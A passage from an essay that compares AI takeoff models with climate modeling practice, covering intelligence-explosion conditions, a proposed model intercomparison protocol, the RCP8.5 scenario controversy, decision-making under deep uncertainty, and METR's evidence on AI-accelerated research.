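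where R is research output, δ is a constant, λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. As A rises, efficiency grows in proportion to A^η, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ). An explosion requires both

λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

where σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily work on one task makes up for a lack of work on another.

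The first condition is about the supply of AI labor. If AI learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, a fixed amount of compute has to cover more and more tasks, and the AI workforce never grows.

The second condition is that the share of tasks needing a person keeps shrinking fast enough to raise the limit on research output. With σ at 0.61, unlimited AI labor could raise output only about sixfold if half the tasks still needed a person, and about 370-fold if a tenth did.

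Nobody can observe η, μ or β directly, but the conditions can be rewritten using measured growth rates. Efficiency meets its condition if it grows faster than research effort. Tadepalli puts efficiency growth at 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale (about 2.5-fold) and staff growth at leading laboratories at 0.86 (about 2.4-fold). The ratio of the logarithmic rates is 1.07, barely above the required 1.

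For capability, Tadepalli combines METR's time horizons with the distribution of research work across tasks of different lengths. Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. The ratio is 3.45 after excluding the horizon growth that came from larger training runs.

The ranges around these figures are wide. In 200,000 random draws of the inputs, the efficiency condition holds in 56 percent, the capability condition in 85 percent, and both in 49 percent. In another 37 percent, only slow efficiency growth prevents an explosion.

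Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the variance in whether an explosion occurs. Knowing all five other inputs would remove 24 percent, and the remaining 31 percent comes from interactions between efficiency progress and those inputs. When the draws are ranked by efficiency progress, an explosion occurs in none of the slowest fifth and in 85 percent of the fastest fifth.

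Tadepalli's estimate of efficiency progress combines four measurements. The last column below divides each by the 0.86 growth in research staff.

| What the measurement tracks | Growth per year (log scale) | Weight | Ratio if used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to run AI at a fixed score on science questions | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Compute needed to train language models to a fixed level | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
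| Compute needed for a fixed level of image recognition | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Training improvements that help equally at any scale | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

The first measurement gets half the weight because it is the only one about running AI systems, as the model requires, but it comes from a small set of open models over about a year and a half. Weighting all four equally would lower the average to 0.79 and the ratio to 0.92, so the central case would no longer be an explosion. Tadepalli's finding that efficiency is the likelier bottleneck is more secure, because efficiency has the lower ratio in 80 percent of draws.

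### A small protocol for takeoff models

Forecasters have already begun comparing takeoff models. When the AI Futures Project released its model, it described the dates from Davidson's model and GATE alongside its own. Tadepalli lists published estimates of the efficiency ratio, with central values from 0.8 to as much as 4. Both comparisons use finished results, each of which still depends on its authors' own inputs.

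A first joint exercise could be much smaller than a climate intercomparison. All the models would use the same path for the leading AI developer's computing power, such as fourfold growth each year through 2028 and 50 percent a year after that. The protocol would also fix the number of human researchers and the division of compute between training, experiments and running AI. GATE's planner normally calculates investment, so users would have to override it, much as the climate groups adjusted their technology settings to reach a common growth rate.

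"General AI" is a poor common milestone because each team defines it differently. Milestones based on the pace of research would be easier to match:

- AI makes software progress twice as fast as the same people and hardware would without it.
- AI makes it ten times as fast.
- AI can do every task in AI research.

The first two would be blank for GATE, because it doesn't represent AI's contribution to research. The third would be blank for Tadepalli's model, because some tasks in it always need people. The protocol should accept "not represented" as an answer. Otherwise it would exclude models for having a different structure, which is the complaint about the IPCC's template. The blanks are also a useful record of what each model omits.

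Three diagnostic runs would then test the equations.

| Run | Change to the inputs | What each team reports |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen inputs | Compute and human staff stop growing when AI doubles the pace of research | Time taken by each further doubling of software efficiency |
| Doubled staff | AI help is off and the number of researchers doubles permanently | Growth rate of software efficiency over time |
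| Weaker start | Today's AI has a hundredth of its measured ability | Delay to each milestone |

The second and third runs would have caught two known errors in the timelines model published with *AI 2027*. In that model, the speedup from faster research was permanent, and the curve did not account for AI's starting ability. With the AI Futures Model's median β of 0.315 and no duplicated work, doubling the staff should at first double the growth rate of software efficiency, but the rate should return to its starting level once efficiency has risen about ninefold.

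The frozen run would put the two explosion results into the same units, but the published numbers already allow a rough comparison. In the AI Futures Model's median case, with only taste improving, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 5 percent longer than the last (2^(0.315 − 0.248) = 1.05). At Tadepalli's baseline, each doubling eventually takes up to 4 percent less time than the last. The two teams don't measure exactly the same kind of efficiency, but both central cases are close to the point where doublings switch from slowing down to speeding up. Both teams then draw from wide ranges around these cases, so neither 38 nor 49 percent is surprising, and their similarity is little evidence that either is right.

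Takeoff modelers could skip the fitted formulas that Gillingham and colleagues used. Those formulas worked because the climate models responded smoothly to their inputs, but a quadratic fitted to a takeoff model would blur the threshold at which an explosion begins. The AI Futures Model runs on a public website, and Tadepalli has published code, so an outsider could start with these two without waiting for a central organization. The final results should include one summary per model, because a team that submits ten thousand simulations hasn't supplied more evidence than a team that submits ten.

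The protocol would still miss errors that the models share. It fixes the path of compute, so it would hide any shared mistake about chip factories, electricity or an embargo. Neither GATE nor the AI Futures Model has a separate limit on training data, so both could give the same date even if a data shortage would make it impossible. All the models discussed here also use some version of the same research equation, in which β stays constant however far the technology advances.

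The AI Futures Model and Tadepalli's model also both rely on METR's tests. METR's tasks have automatic scoring and a clearly defined scope, which much real research lacks. Tadepalli's data for estimating how quickly longer horizons automate research included only 15 tasks with measured human times of more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. If success on such tasks is a poor guide to projects that last months, both models will be wrong in the same direction. The organizers could test for this by asking each team for one more run that replaces time horizons with another measure of ability, such as how much AI speeds up a company's programmers.

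## The highest-emission scenario and planning without agreed probabilities

A comparison protocol can give every takeoff model the same path for computing power without anyone saying how likely that path is. Climate modelers have handled emissions this way for decades. They write a few scenarios and run them through the same models without assigning probabilities. This suits the modelers, who mostly want to see how the climate responds to different emissions, but it has served planners less well. The clearest example is RCP8.5, a very high emissions pathway that many readers took for a forecast.

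### The argument of 2001

In 2000 the IPCC published a set of emissions scenarios to 2100. It defined a scenario as a coherent and plausible description of a possible future, said that scenarios were not predictions, and gave none of them a probability. Its 2001 assessment used the scenarios to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C by 2100.

Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford, objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), arguing that the first step in combating global warming was to assess how likely it was. A government would prepare very differently for 1.4 °C of warming than for 5.8 °C, and it can't judge which to take more seriously from a range without probabilities.

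Two months later, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) took the opposite view in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. They wrote that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess which was most likely. Nakicenovic had led the work on the IPCC's scenarios.

There are good reasons to be wary of assigning probabilities to emissions scenarios. The warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide is a property of the climate, so evidence can narrow the range, but coal use in 2080 depends on laws that nobody has written yet, and a forecast may influence those laws. If a panel gave high emissions a 5 percent chance, governments might do less to prevent them, which would make them more likely. But a city building a sea wall has to assume something about emissions anyway, and whoever makes that guess probably knows less about energy than the people who developed the scenario.

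Schneider kept working on probabilities, for example in *Probabilistic assessment of "dangerous" climate change and emissions pathways* (Schneider and Mastrandrea, 2005). The scenario writers continued to produce scenarios without probabilities.

### From worst case to business as usual

For the IPCC's fifth assessment, modelers didn't have time to write new social and economic stories before the climate runs had to start. They chose four levels of radiative forcing for 2100 and picked a published emissions path that reached each one. The four paths became known as RCPs, and *The representative concentration pathways* (Van Vuuren, Edmonds and colleagues, 2011) gives an overview of them. The highest reached 8.5 watts per square meter.

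*RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) describes the assumptions behind that number. Population grows fast, incomes grow slowly, technology improves modestly, and governments adopt no climate policy. By 2100 coal use has risen about fivefold and carbon dioxide emissions have tripled. The IPCC's 2013 report projected that warming on this path would average 4.3 °C over the last two decades of the century.

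RCP8.5 stood at about the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios that modelers had published by then. That rank would have meant a 10 percent chance of something worse only if the spread of published scenarios matched the real odds, and even then only in a world without climate policy.

Many users dropped both qualifications. Some papers called RCP8.5 "business as usual", as though it were the likely result of doing nothing. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) attributes this partly to poor communication between the energy modelers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. Outside science, consultants and banks also treated later scenarios from the same series as predictions, according to Gavin Schmidt's *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026), and adaptation planners often assumed that one particular path was the most likely.

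The scale of the misuse is uncertain. The energy analyst Michael Liebreich found 105,000 papers on Google Scholar that mention RCP8.5, and in *RCP 8.5 is officially bollox* he suggests that perhaps most of them use it inappropriately. He doesn't give a count of the inappropriate uses, and some of the papers may use RCP8.5 appropriately, as a worst case.

In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for the scenario. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters urged colleagues in *Nature* to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. They argued that falling clean-energy costs and flat coal use were making it less plausible every year. In its 2022 report on mitigation, the IPCC said that high-end scenarios had become "considerably less likely" but could not be ruled out. The panel was now stating likelihoods, though in words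 rather than numbers, two decades after the earlier exchange in *Nature*.

### A lower top scenario in 2026

In April 2026 the group that designs scenarios for the next round of climate model runs replaced the whole set. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) calls the emissions of SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, implausible, citing the falling cost of renewables, new climate policies and recent emissions. The new top scenario, named High, assumes that governments roll back existing policies.

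Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model. The High scenario leads to 3.3 °C of warming by 2100, compared with 4.7 °C for SSP5-8.5, and has about half the carbon dioxide emissions from 2024 to 2100. The bottom of the range rose slightly, because emissions did not fall after 2020 as the lowest of the old scenarios had assumed.

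*Factcheck* (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026) points out that the IPCC does not write the scenarios and had not admitted that its projections were wrong, contrary to what President Trump posted in May. The more serious argument is over whether RCP8.5 was ever plausible.

Roger Pielke Jr., a long-standing critic of how researchers use RCP8.5, says that climate policy did not make the scenario implausible. In *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy*, he says the scenario needed about five times the world's proven coal reserves, factories that turn coal into motor fuel, and solar panel prices that stopped falling at their historical rate. He judges a scenario by what its authors could have known when they wrote it, so in his view later progress could not have made RCP8.5 implausible.

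Hausfather and colleagues concede part of this. They write that a tripling of emissions may never have been very plausible, but a doubling was possible. No-policy scenarios averaged about 3.5 °C of warming by 2100, and the new scenario for current policies gives about 2.8 °C by their calculation. They therefore credit policy and technology with about 0.7 °C of the 1.7 °C difference between RCP8.5 and current policies.

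Critics of the scenario also have the benefit of hindsight. In *An assessment of current policy scenarios over the 21st century*, Hausfather recalls that many researchers around 2010 expected about 4 °C of warming by 2100. Pielke himself, with two co-authors, complained in 2008 that the IPCC's scenarios assumed too much spontaneous decarbonization. Pielke has the better case on coal reserves, but it doesn't show which lower-emission path the world was on. Without knowing that path, nobody can work out how much credit policy deserves.

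It would have helped to publish a probability for RCP8.5 in 2011. Detlef van Vuuren now says it was always meant as a low-probability, high-risk scenario. But "low" could have meant 10 percent or one in a thousand, and the two probabilities would have justified very different sea walls.

The new set may restart the same argument. In High, the world burns considerably more fossil fuel than the known reserves contain, though less than geologists think exists in total. Van Vuuren and colleagues again decline to give probabilities. They know of probabilistic projections, including the ones behind the GIVE model, but say that these rest on judgments the field does not widely share. They still make probability judgments without numbers, since they require every scenario to be plausible, define plausible as having a non-negligible likelihood, and expect High to be less likely than the scenarios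 in the middle.

The seven scenarios also deliberately leave out harm from climate change to the economy, because researchers who study such harm will use the scenarios as inputs and would otherwise count it twice. The omission matters most in High, where including the harm would presumably make people poorer and might reduce their emissions.

The lack of an agreed probability matters little for physical experiments. Schmidt gives two examples. Even when driven by RCP8.5, ice-sheet models simulated slower melting in Greenland than was actually occurring, so the exaggerated forcing may have given the more realistic result. And when the IPCC wanted to describe a world 4 °C warmer, it had enough model runs to average only if it included the most extreme scenario, and how the simulated world got that hot hardly matters for such a description.

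A lower top scenario also doesn't rule out a very hot world. The WCRP, which coordinates the model runs, warns in its *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* that warming could still exceed 4 °C by 2100. In Hausfather's runs, warming has a 5 percent chance of passing 4.4 °C under the High scenario.

### An expected loss with no finite value

Emissions in 2100 are subject to deep uncertainty, meaning that people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the values at stake. Schneider responded by supplying probabilities anyway. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 2009 that this can also fail. The argument for his "dismal theorem", the result behind the infinite losses in his dispute with Nordhaus, has three steps.

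1. Nobody has observed a world 8 °C warmer, so researchers have to infer the chance of extreme outcomes from limited data. Doubt about the spread of a distribution makes extremes more likely than a bell curve implies. Their probability shrinks slowly as they get worse, and statisticians call this a fat tail.
2. Economists usually assume that a dollar matters more to people the poorer they are. In the standard equations, well-being falls without limit as consumption approaches zero.
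3. The expected loss is the sum of each outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. If harm grows faster than probability shrinks, the sum never settles at a finite value.

As an invented example, let c be the share of today's consumption that survives a climate disaster, and measure harm as 1/c, one of the standard forms. Suppose the chance of consumption falling to c or lower is 1/(1 + ln(1/c))³. The last column gives the average harm if consumption cannot fall below the level in that row.

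| Consumption that survives | Chance of falling this low | Harm | Average harm with a floor here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.57% | 100 | 2.8 |
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 10,000 | 16 |
| 0.0001% | 0.03% | 1,000,000 | 400 |

Each row is 100 times worse than the one above, but its probability is only three to six times smaller. With no floor, the average is infinite. If the probability fell in proportion to c² instead, the average would be about 2 wherever the floor was set.

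An infinite loss cannot guide the choice of policy, because every plan that leaves the tail in place is infinitely bad. Gupta (2020), in *Has Economics Caught Up with Climate Science?*, recounts Weitzman's conclusion that cost-benefit analysis is meaningless in such cases, and that people should cut emissions mainly as insurance against catastrophe.

Nordhaus replied in 2009 that the theorem holds only under narrow conditions. The tail has to be fat enough, and well-being has to fall without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition implies that people would give up almost everything they own to remove a minute chance of losing all consumption, such as from an asteroid impact, and nobody behaves that way. If either condition fails, the expected loss is finite and ordinary analysis can proceed.

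He was right that the infinity comes from the equations and not from the climate. But someone still has to choose the floor without data to determine where it belongs, and the table shows that moving it from 1 percent to 0.0001 percent raises the average harm more than a hundredfold. Modelers already make choices of this kind. In one stochastic version of DICE that Cai reviews, the builders replaced unbounded random shocks to the economy with bounded ones, which keeps the expectations finite.

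Gupta prefers to keep cost-benefit analysis and make the damage curve much steeper. In 2012, Weitzman himself proposed a curve in which 6 °C of warming destroys half of world output, four times the loss in DICE-2023. A steeper curve gives a usable answer, but it again depends on a judgment about conditions nobody has seen.

AI forecasters will face the same problem if they treat human extinction as an infinite loss. A policy that leaves a 10 percent chance of extinction and one that leaves a 1 percent chance would then have the same expected loss, although almost everyone would prefer the second.

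### Robust decision making

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed a different approach to deep uncertainty, called robust decision making. Analysts start with a few candidate policies, whereas they would normally agree on probabilities first and then calculate the best policy. They run each candidate through hundreds or thousands of futures, without weighting them by probability, and look for the conditions under which it fails, such as high climate sensitivity combined with slow technical progress. Then they choose, or design, a policy that performs acceptably across most of the futures. They consider probabilities at the end, by asking how likely the bad conditions would have to be to change their choice.

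Hausfather's results allow a simple version of the search. He ran each new emissions path through 841 versions of a climate model. Suppose a government wants to keep warming in 2100 below 3 °C.

| Emissions path | Median warming | 5th to 95th percentile | Stays below 3 °C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very Low | 1.6 °C | 1.1 to 2.5 °C | Throughout the range |
| Low | 1.8 °C | 1.3 to 2.7 °C | Throughout the range |
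| Medium-to-Low | 2.3 °C | 1.7 to 3.3 °C | Not if the climate is very sensitive |
| Medium | 2.9 °C | 2.2 to 3.9 °C | In a little over half of the versions |
| High | 3.3 °C | 2.6 to 4.4 °C | Only if the climate is fairly insensitive |

A government that looked only at medians would accept the Medium path, which continues current policies, even though that path misses the target in nearly half of the climates. The Low path meets the target across the whole range, but like every path that limits warming, it depends on removing a great deal of carbon dioxide from the air. Even the Very Low path needs 655 billion tons of removal by 2150. A fuller analysis would therefore also vary how much removal is possible, and might find that the Low path misses the target if removal is limited.

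In 2019, Jonathan Lamontagne and colleagues ran a much larger search, simulating more than five million futures. They concluded that robust paths to a tolerable climate require immediate global action.

### A regret table for takeoff

One way to compare policies without probabilities is to calculate regret, the difference between a policy's result in some future and the best result any candidate policy could have achieved in that future. In the example below, takeoff is fast if AI goes from replacing a company's programmers to superintelligence within a year, medium if that takes one to three years, and slow if it takes longer. A government can wait and regulate once problems appear. It can prepare by requiring companies to report their progress, training inspectors and rehearsing a pause. Or it can cap the size of training runs now. The losses are invented, in arbitrary units, and include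 both harm from AI and missed benefits.

| Policy | Cost if slow | Cost if medium | Cost if fast | Regret (slow, medium, fast) | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 40 | 100 | 0, 15, 55 | 55 |
| Prepare | 15 | 25 | 60 | 5, 0, 15 | 15 |
| Cap | 40 | 35 | 45 | 30, 10, 0 | 30 |

Preparing has the smallest largest regret. It is the best policy only in the medium case, but it is never far from the best.

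In the table, preparing has the lowest expected cost over a wide range of the disputed probabilities. If slow and medium takeoffs are equally likely, capping has a lower expected cost than preparing only when the chance of a fast takeoff is above 54 percent. Waiting is best only if a slow takeoff is very likely, above about 85 percent when the other two are equally likely. Two officials who put the chance of a fast takeoff at 10 and 50 percent could therefore both support preparing. With the chances from Lifland's adjusted forecast of December 2025 (30 percent fast, 30 percent medium and 40 percent slow), the expected costs are 46 for waiting, 31.5 for preparing and 40 for capping.

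Under this rule, though, adding a policy that the government would reject can change which policy it chooses. Suppose it also considers an international ban, which costs 70 in a slow takeoff, 60 in a medium one and 10 in a fast one. The ban's largest regret is 60, so the government would reject it. But the ban reduces the lowest available cost in a fast takeoff from 45 to 10, which raises the largest regret of preparing to 50 and that of capping to only 35. The government would now choose the cap. Anyone who controls the list of policies can therefore influence the result, and so can anyone who controls the list of futures, since a future left off the list gets no weight.

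The search for failures should transfer well to AI. Takeoff models need little compute, so a forecaster could test a policy against thousands of combinations of chip supply, research taste and diminishing returns. Estimating the damage from each outcome is harder. Climate economists have estimates, though they have argued over them for more than 30 years, whereas nobody has a comparable estimate of the harm from a badly managed takeoff. An analyst can partly avoid the problem by testing for a specific failure, as in the 3 °C table. For example, the analyst could test whether a reporting rule gives the government at least three months' warning before AI takes over AI research.

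### AI scenarios and their readers

*AI 2027* describes its scenario as a best guess that aims for accurate prediction, while noting that it is one of many possible futures. Its separate forecasts give probability distributions for some milestones, but the introduction gives no probability for the story as a whole.

That probability would have been tiny. Even a story with only ten steps, each 80 percent likely to follow from the last, has an 11 percent chance of happening in full. The milestone dates are a fairer test, and the title was misleading about them, because Lifland's and Kokotajlo's median dates for a superhuman coder were both later than the date in the story.

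*AI 2027* reached readers who were unlikely to open a supplement. Vice President Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, puts the scenario's readership in the millions. Readers have also judged it as a forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) credits it with predicting how quickly coding agents took over in early 2026, though the blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped write *AI 2027* and so is not an independent judge.

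In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a scenario with a different purpose. In it, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The announcement describes the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction, though one "plausible enough to aim for". It gives no probability that such a deal will happen. Its one forecast is that without the deal, superintelligence would have come in 2030.

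The label mostly worked, in that Axios reported the scenario as a proposal and Astral Codex Ten called it a wish list. But a consultant the project had paid for criticism found it hard to tell which events the authors wanted and which they had included for realism. He had advised them to remove every date after the deal, and he feared that many people would remember only that safety advocates recommended handing power to AI by 2040. One reader of his critique asked for the missing probability, and expected it to be too low for the plan to be worth thinking about.

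Other groups publish sets of scenarios, as climate modelers do. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, has five, each with two endings. They differ in whether AI-automated research speeds up progress or progress levels off, and in whether one developer dominates or several compete. CFG offers them to show which policy problems follow from which assumptions, not as a prediction of one outcome. The British government's Office for Science likewise published five scenarios for 2030 in 2023, which it presented as plausible but not as predictions.

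A set of ten endings has an advantage over a single story because readers can't mistake all ten for the forecast. They can still mistake one of them for it, as readers did with RCP8.5, which was one of a set of four scenarios.

### When planners supply the probabilities

People who receive scenarios without weights often weight them equally, perhaps without noticing. The seven new climate scenarios have an average warming of 2.3 °C in 2100, well below the 2.9 °C for current policies. The average is lower because the designers included three low scenarios to study different ways of meeting the Paris climate goals, not because they judged low warming more likely. An average of CFG's five AI scenarios would likewise reflect how CFG divided up the subject.

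Experts also supply their own weights. Hausfather's review found a median estimate of 2.7 °C for current policies, but in a survey he cites, 58 percent of IPCC authors saw at least an even chance of reaching 3 °C by 2100. They may well be right to be more pessimistic than the published scenarios, but a planner who had only the scenarios would not know about their pessimism.

Leaving out probabilities also protects scenario writers from being wrong. If one of CFG's ten endings comes close to what happens, nobody will be able to say whether CFG had thought it likely. A forecaster who had given that ending 40 percent would deserve more credit than one who had given it 5 percent. Without such numbers, scenario writers cannot learn from their record the way Lifland and Kokotajlo have begun to.

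Grubler and Nakicenovic still have a point about human choices, and climate practice suggests a compromise. Hausfather gives probabilities for how much the world will warm if governments follow the Medium path, but not for whether they will follow it. A takeoff forecaster can likewise give separate probabilities for the length of takeoff under each policy. Forecasters who disagree could publish a range of probabilities, and readers could check whether the decision depends on which number in the range they use.

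The drawback is that a conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. *AI 2040* would need to state both the chance that the United States and China make the deal and the chance that, if they do, superintelligence does not arrive before 2040. If there is no deal, only the first forecast can be scored.

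## Where climate and AI differ as things to model

Climate modelers derive their probabilities of warming from equations that physicists have tested against measurements for decades. Takeoff forecasters have no such equations. AI also changes faster than the climate, and more of the information about it is secret.

### Physics and growth equations

Climate sensitivity, the warming from doubled carbon dioxide, is among the most important numbers in the physical part of an IAM. In 1979 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney put it between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, and in 2013 the IPCC still gave the same range. *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) found a two-in-three chance that it lies between 2.6 and 3.9 °C. The paper combined evidence on how clouds and other processes respond to warming, on recorded temperatures,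 and on climates of the distant past. A value below 2 °C is hard to reconcile with any of these, and the amount of cooling in the last ice age is strong evidence against a value above 4.5 °C.

Sherwood and colleagues still had to judge how far the kinds of evidence depend on one another. They also used climate models to help interpret every kind, so a single flaw in the models could affect them all. But when they tried less favorable assumptions, the range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5 °C.

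The nearest equivalent in takeoff models is the rate at which better software reduces the computing power AI needs for a given result. The four estimates that Tadepalli collected range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year on a natural-log scale. After five years, AI would need about 64 percent of the computing power it needs now for the same result at the lowest rate, and about 1/350 of it at the highest.

Some of this thirteenfold gap comes from definitions. The lowest estimate excludes improvements that help more in larger training runs, and those improvements made up most of the progress in the study that produced the estimate. The other three estimates are close together, but each is uncertain. The 90 percent range for the highest is 0.43 to 1.91, a factor of more than four. The 90 percent range for climate sensitivity is 2.3 to 4.7 °C, a factor of about two.

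An error of a given size can also distort a takeoff model's results more than an integrated assessment model's. In DICE, the social cost of carbon rises roughly in proportion to the damage coefficient. In Tadepalli's central case, lowering the returns to efficiency research by about 6 percent prevents the intelligence explosion.

Takeoff models have a physical part, since people can count chips and measure their speed. Converting computing power into ability is harder, because ability has no natural unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that a rise of one degree Celsius is the same size at any temperature, whereas a gain of one point on an AI test may reflect a trivial improvement or an enormous one. Test scores can therefore rank two systems without showing how far apart they are.

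The economic side of a climate IAM is about as poorly grounded as a takeoff model, since no theory gives the shape of the damage curve. AI forecasters should therefore compare their equations with the damage function. This is a reason to borrow the itemized allowance, which Barrage and Nordhaus use for this part of DICE. The case for borrowing added modules is weaker, because the best of them draw on physics.

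### Which direction the omissions push

Modelers can usually guess whether to raise or lower DICE's damage estimate, even without knowing by how much, because including most of the omissions on EPA's list would raise the social cost of carbon. Takeoff models, by contrast, omit processes that would change the result in both directions. Tadepalli's model, for example, leaves out experiments' need for computing power, which would slow takeoff, and superhuman research taste, which would speed it up.

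Suppose a forecaster knows that the omissions shift the true date by one year but isn't sure which way, and puts the chance of a delay at p. If the forecaster moves the forecast a year later, the error is zero with probability p and two years otherwise, so the average squared error is 4(1 − p). With no change, it is 1, so the full correction helps only if p is above 75 percent. The correction that minimizes the average squared error is 2p − 1 years, which is 0.8 years when p is 90 percent and zero when p is 50 percent.

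Climate and AI also differ in which assumptions are cautious. Assuming more climate damage is cautious, but the cautious choice for AI takeoff depends on who is using the forecast. A cautious regulator would assume that takeoff will come early, while a cautious investor in data centers would assume that it will come late.

The contrast between the two fields is weaker than it looks, because DICE has to estimate the cost of cutting emissions as well as the damage from climate change, and its omissions can make that cost too low or too high. In DICE, the cost in any year depends on the fraction of emissions cut that year, regardless of earlier cuts. Cutting half of emissions in 2040 costs the same whether the world had already cut 45 percent by 2035 or nothing. Grubb, Wieners and Yang call this assumption a myth in *Modeling myths*. Energy systems typically take 20 to 40 years to change, so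 the model understates the cost of sudden cuts. But it also ignores that clean technology gets cheaper as more of it is built, so it overstates later costs in a world that has been building it for years.

The second omission has turned out to be large. The price of solar power fell by a factor of five in roughly the decade after 2010. That left it well below the 2030 prices that a wide range of institutions had projected in 2011 and 2012.

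The two missing processes have opposite effects on cost, but both make it more worthwhile to start early. Grubb and colleagues think including such dynamics could make the best level of initial spending several times higher. The direction of an error therefore depends on which output a modeler looks at. In a takeoff model, a shortage of training data would delay AI replacing programmers, but developers would keep buying chips in the meantime, so the takeoff that followed might be faster. Lifland's adjustments also made the coder arrive later and the takeoff shorter.

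A flat markup cannot work for takeoff models because the missing processes push results in different directions. This is much less of a problem for an itemized table or a list of omissions, provided that each entry includes its own sign and the output it affects.

### How soon anyone can check a forecast

Climate projections take decades to check, but enough time has passed to check the early ones. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the warming that followed. Ten were consistent with it, four projected too much warming and three too little.

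A projection can fail because its physics is wrong or because people emitted more or less than it assumed. To separate the two, the team compared the warming that each model produced per unit of radiative forcing with the observed ratio, and 14 of the 17 passed. The projections that failed the first test but passed this one include Nordhaus's from 1977 and the middle scenario that James Hansen and co-authors published in 1988, which featured in testimony to Congress. Hansen's scenario overstated warming by about 54 percent, largely because forcing grew more slowly than it assumed.

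Several projections from the 1970s did well partly because two omissions canceled out. The projections left out the time the ocean takes to warm, which made the modeled climate respond too strongly, and greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too weak. Adding only one of the missing processes would probably have made the projections worse.

AI forecasters could evaluate their models in the same two ways. If a takeoff forecast fails, they could rerun the old model with the number of chips companies actually bought to see whether the equations or the inputs were at fault.

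AI modelers would not have to wait long for results. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought there were reasonable arguments that AI might handle eight-hour tasks by August of that year. By August it was clear that AI could not, and he revised his forecast. He put the doubling time of METR's time horizons at about 135 days for 2025, down from about 185 days in 2024. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 110 days. On new and harder tasks with checkable answers, public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours half the time. In March 2025 the figure had been about an hour.

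The speed of this trend is better established than its level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. At 3.6 months per doubling, an error that large would shift the trend's dates by a little over four months. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

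METR's results are also strongest where answers are easy to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests that needed more judgment. METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The systems also graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

Work inside AI companies may be even further from the benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with the tasks that AI completes in real research at OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. For *AI 2027*, the ratios were above 110. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a year and a half at the current pace. The lag may be growing, because OpenAI's internal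 figure grew more slowly than the extrapolation from June to October.

Twelve days before Naam's article, Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the world was several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. Mowshowitz was looking at the speed of research and Naam at the length of tasks, so both could be right. Even results that arrive within months don't settle much if forecasters haven't agreed beforehand which measurement to use.

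### Does evidence from before takeoff test the equations?

Mowshowitz relied on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most direct evidence so far about AI speeding up its own development. METR staff spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speedup. METR's main benchmark analysis gives 1.9, or 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR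 ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and saw no obvious bottleneck in the coming year.

A doubling of research speed is compatible with very different takeoffs, as two invented cases show.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| What AI does today | Speeds up 60 percent of the work sixfold and the rest not at all | Speeds up all of the work twofold |
| Research speed today | 2 times normal | 2 times normal |
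| Research speed if AI becomes ten times faster at the work it helps with | 2.4 times normal | 20 times normal |
| Highest possible speed | 2.5 times normal | No limit |

The overall speedup is the same across the cases today, so telling them apart requires knowing how it is spread across tasks. Tadepalli's model has a similar problem. It treats returns to research as constant, but the data on those returns come from years when people did almost all of the research.

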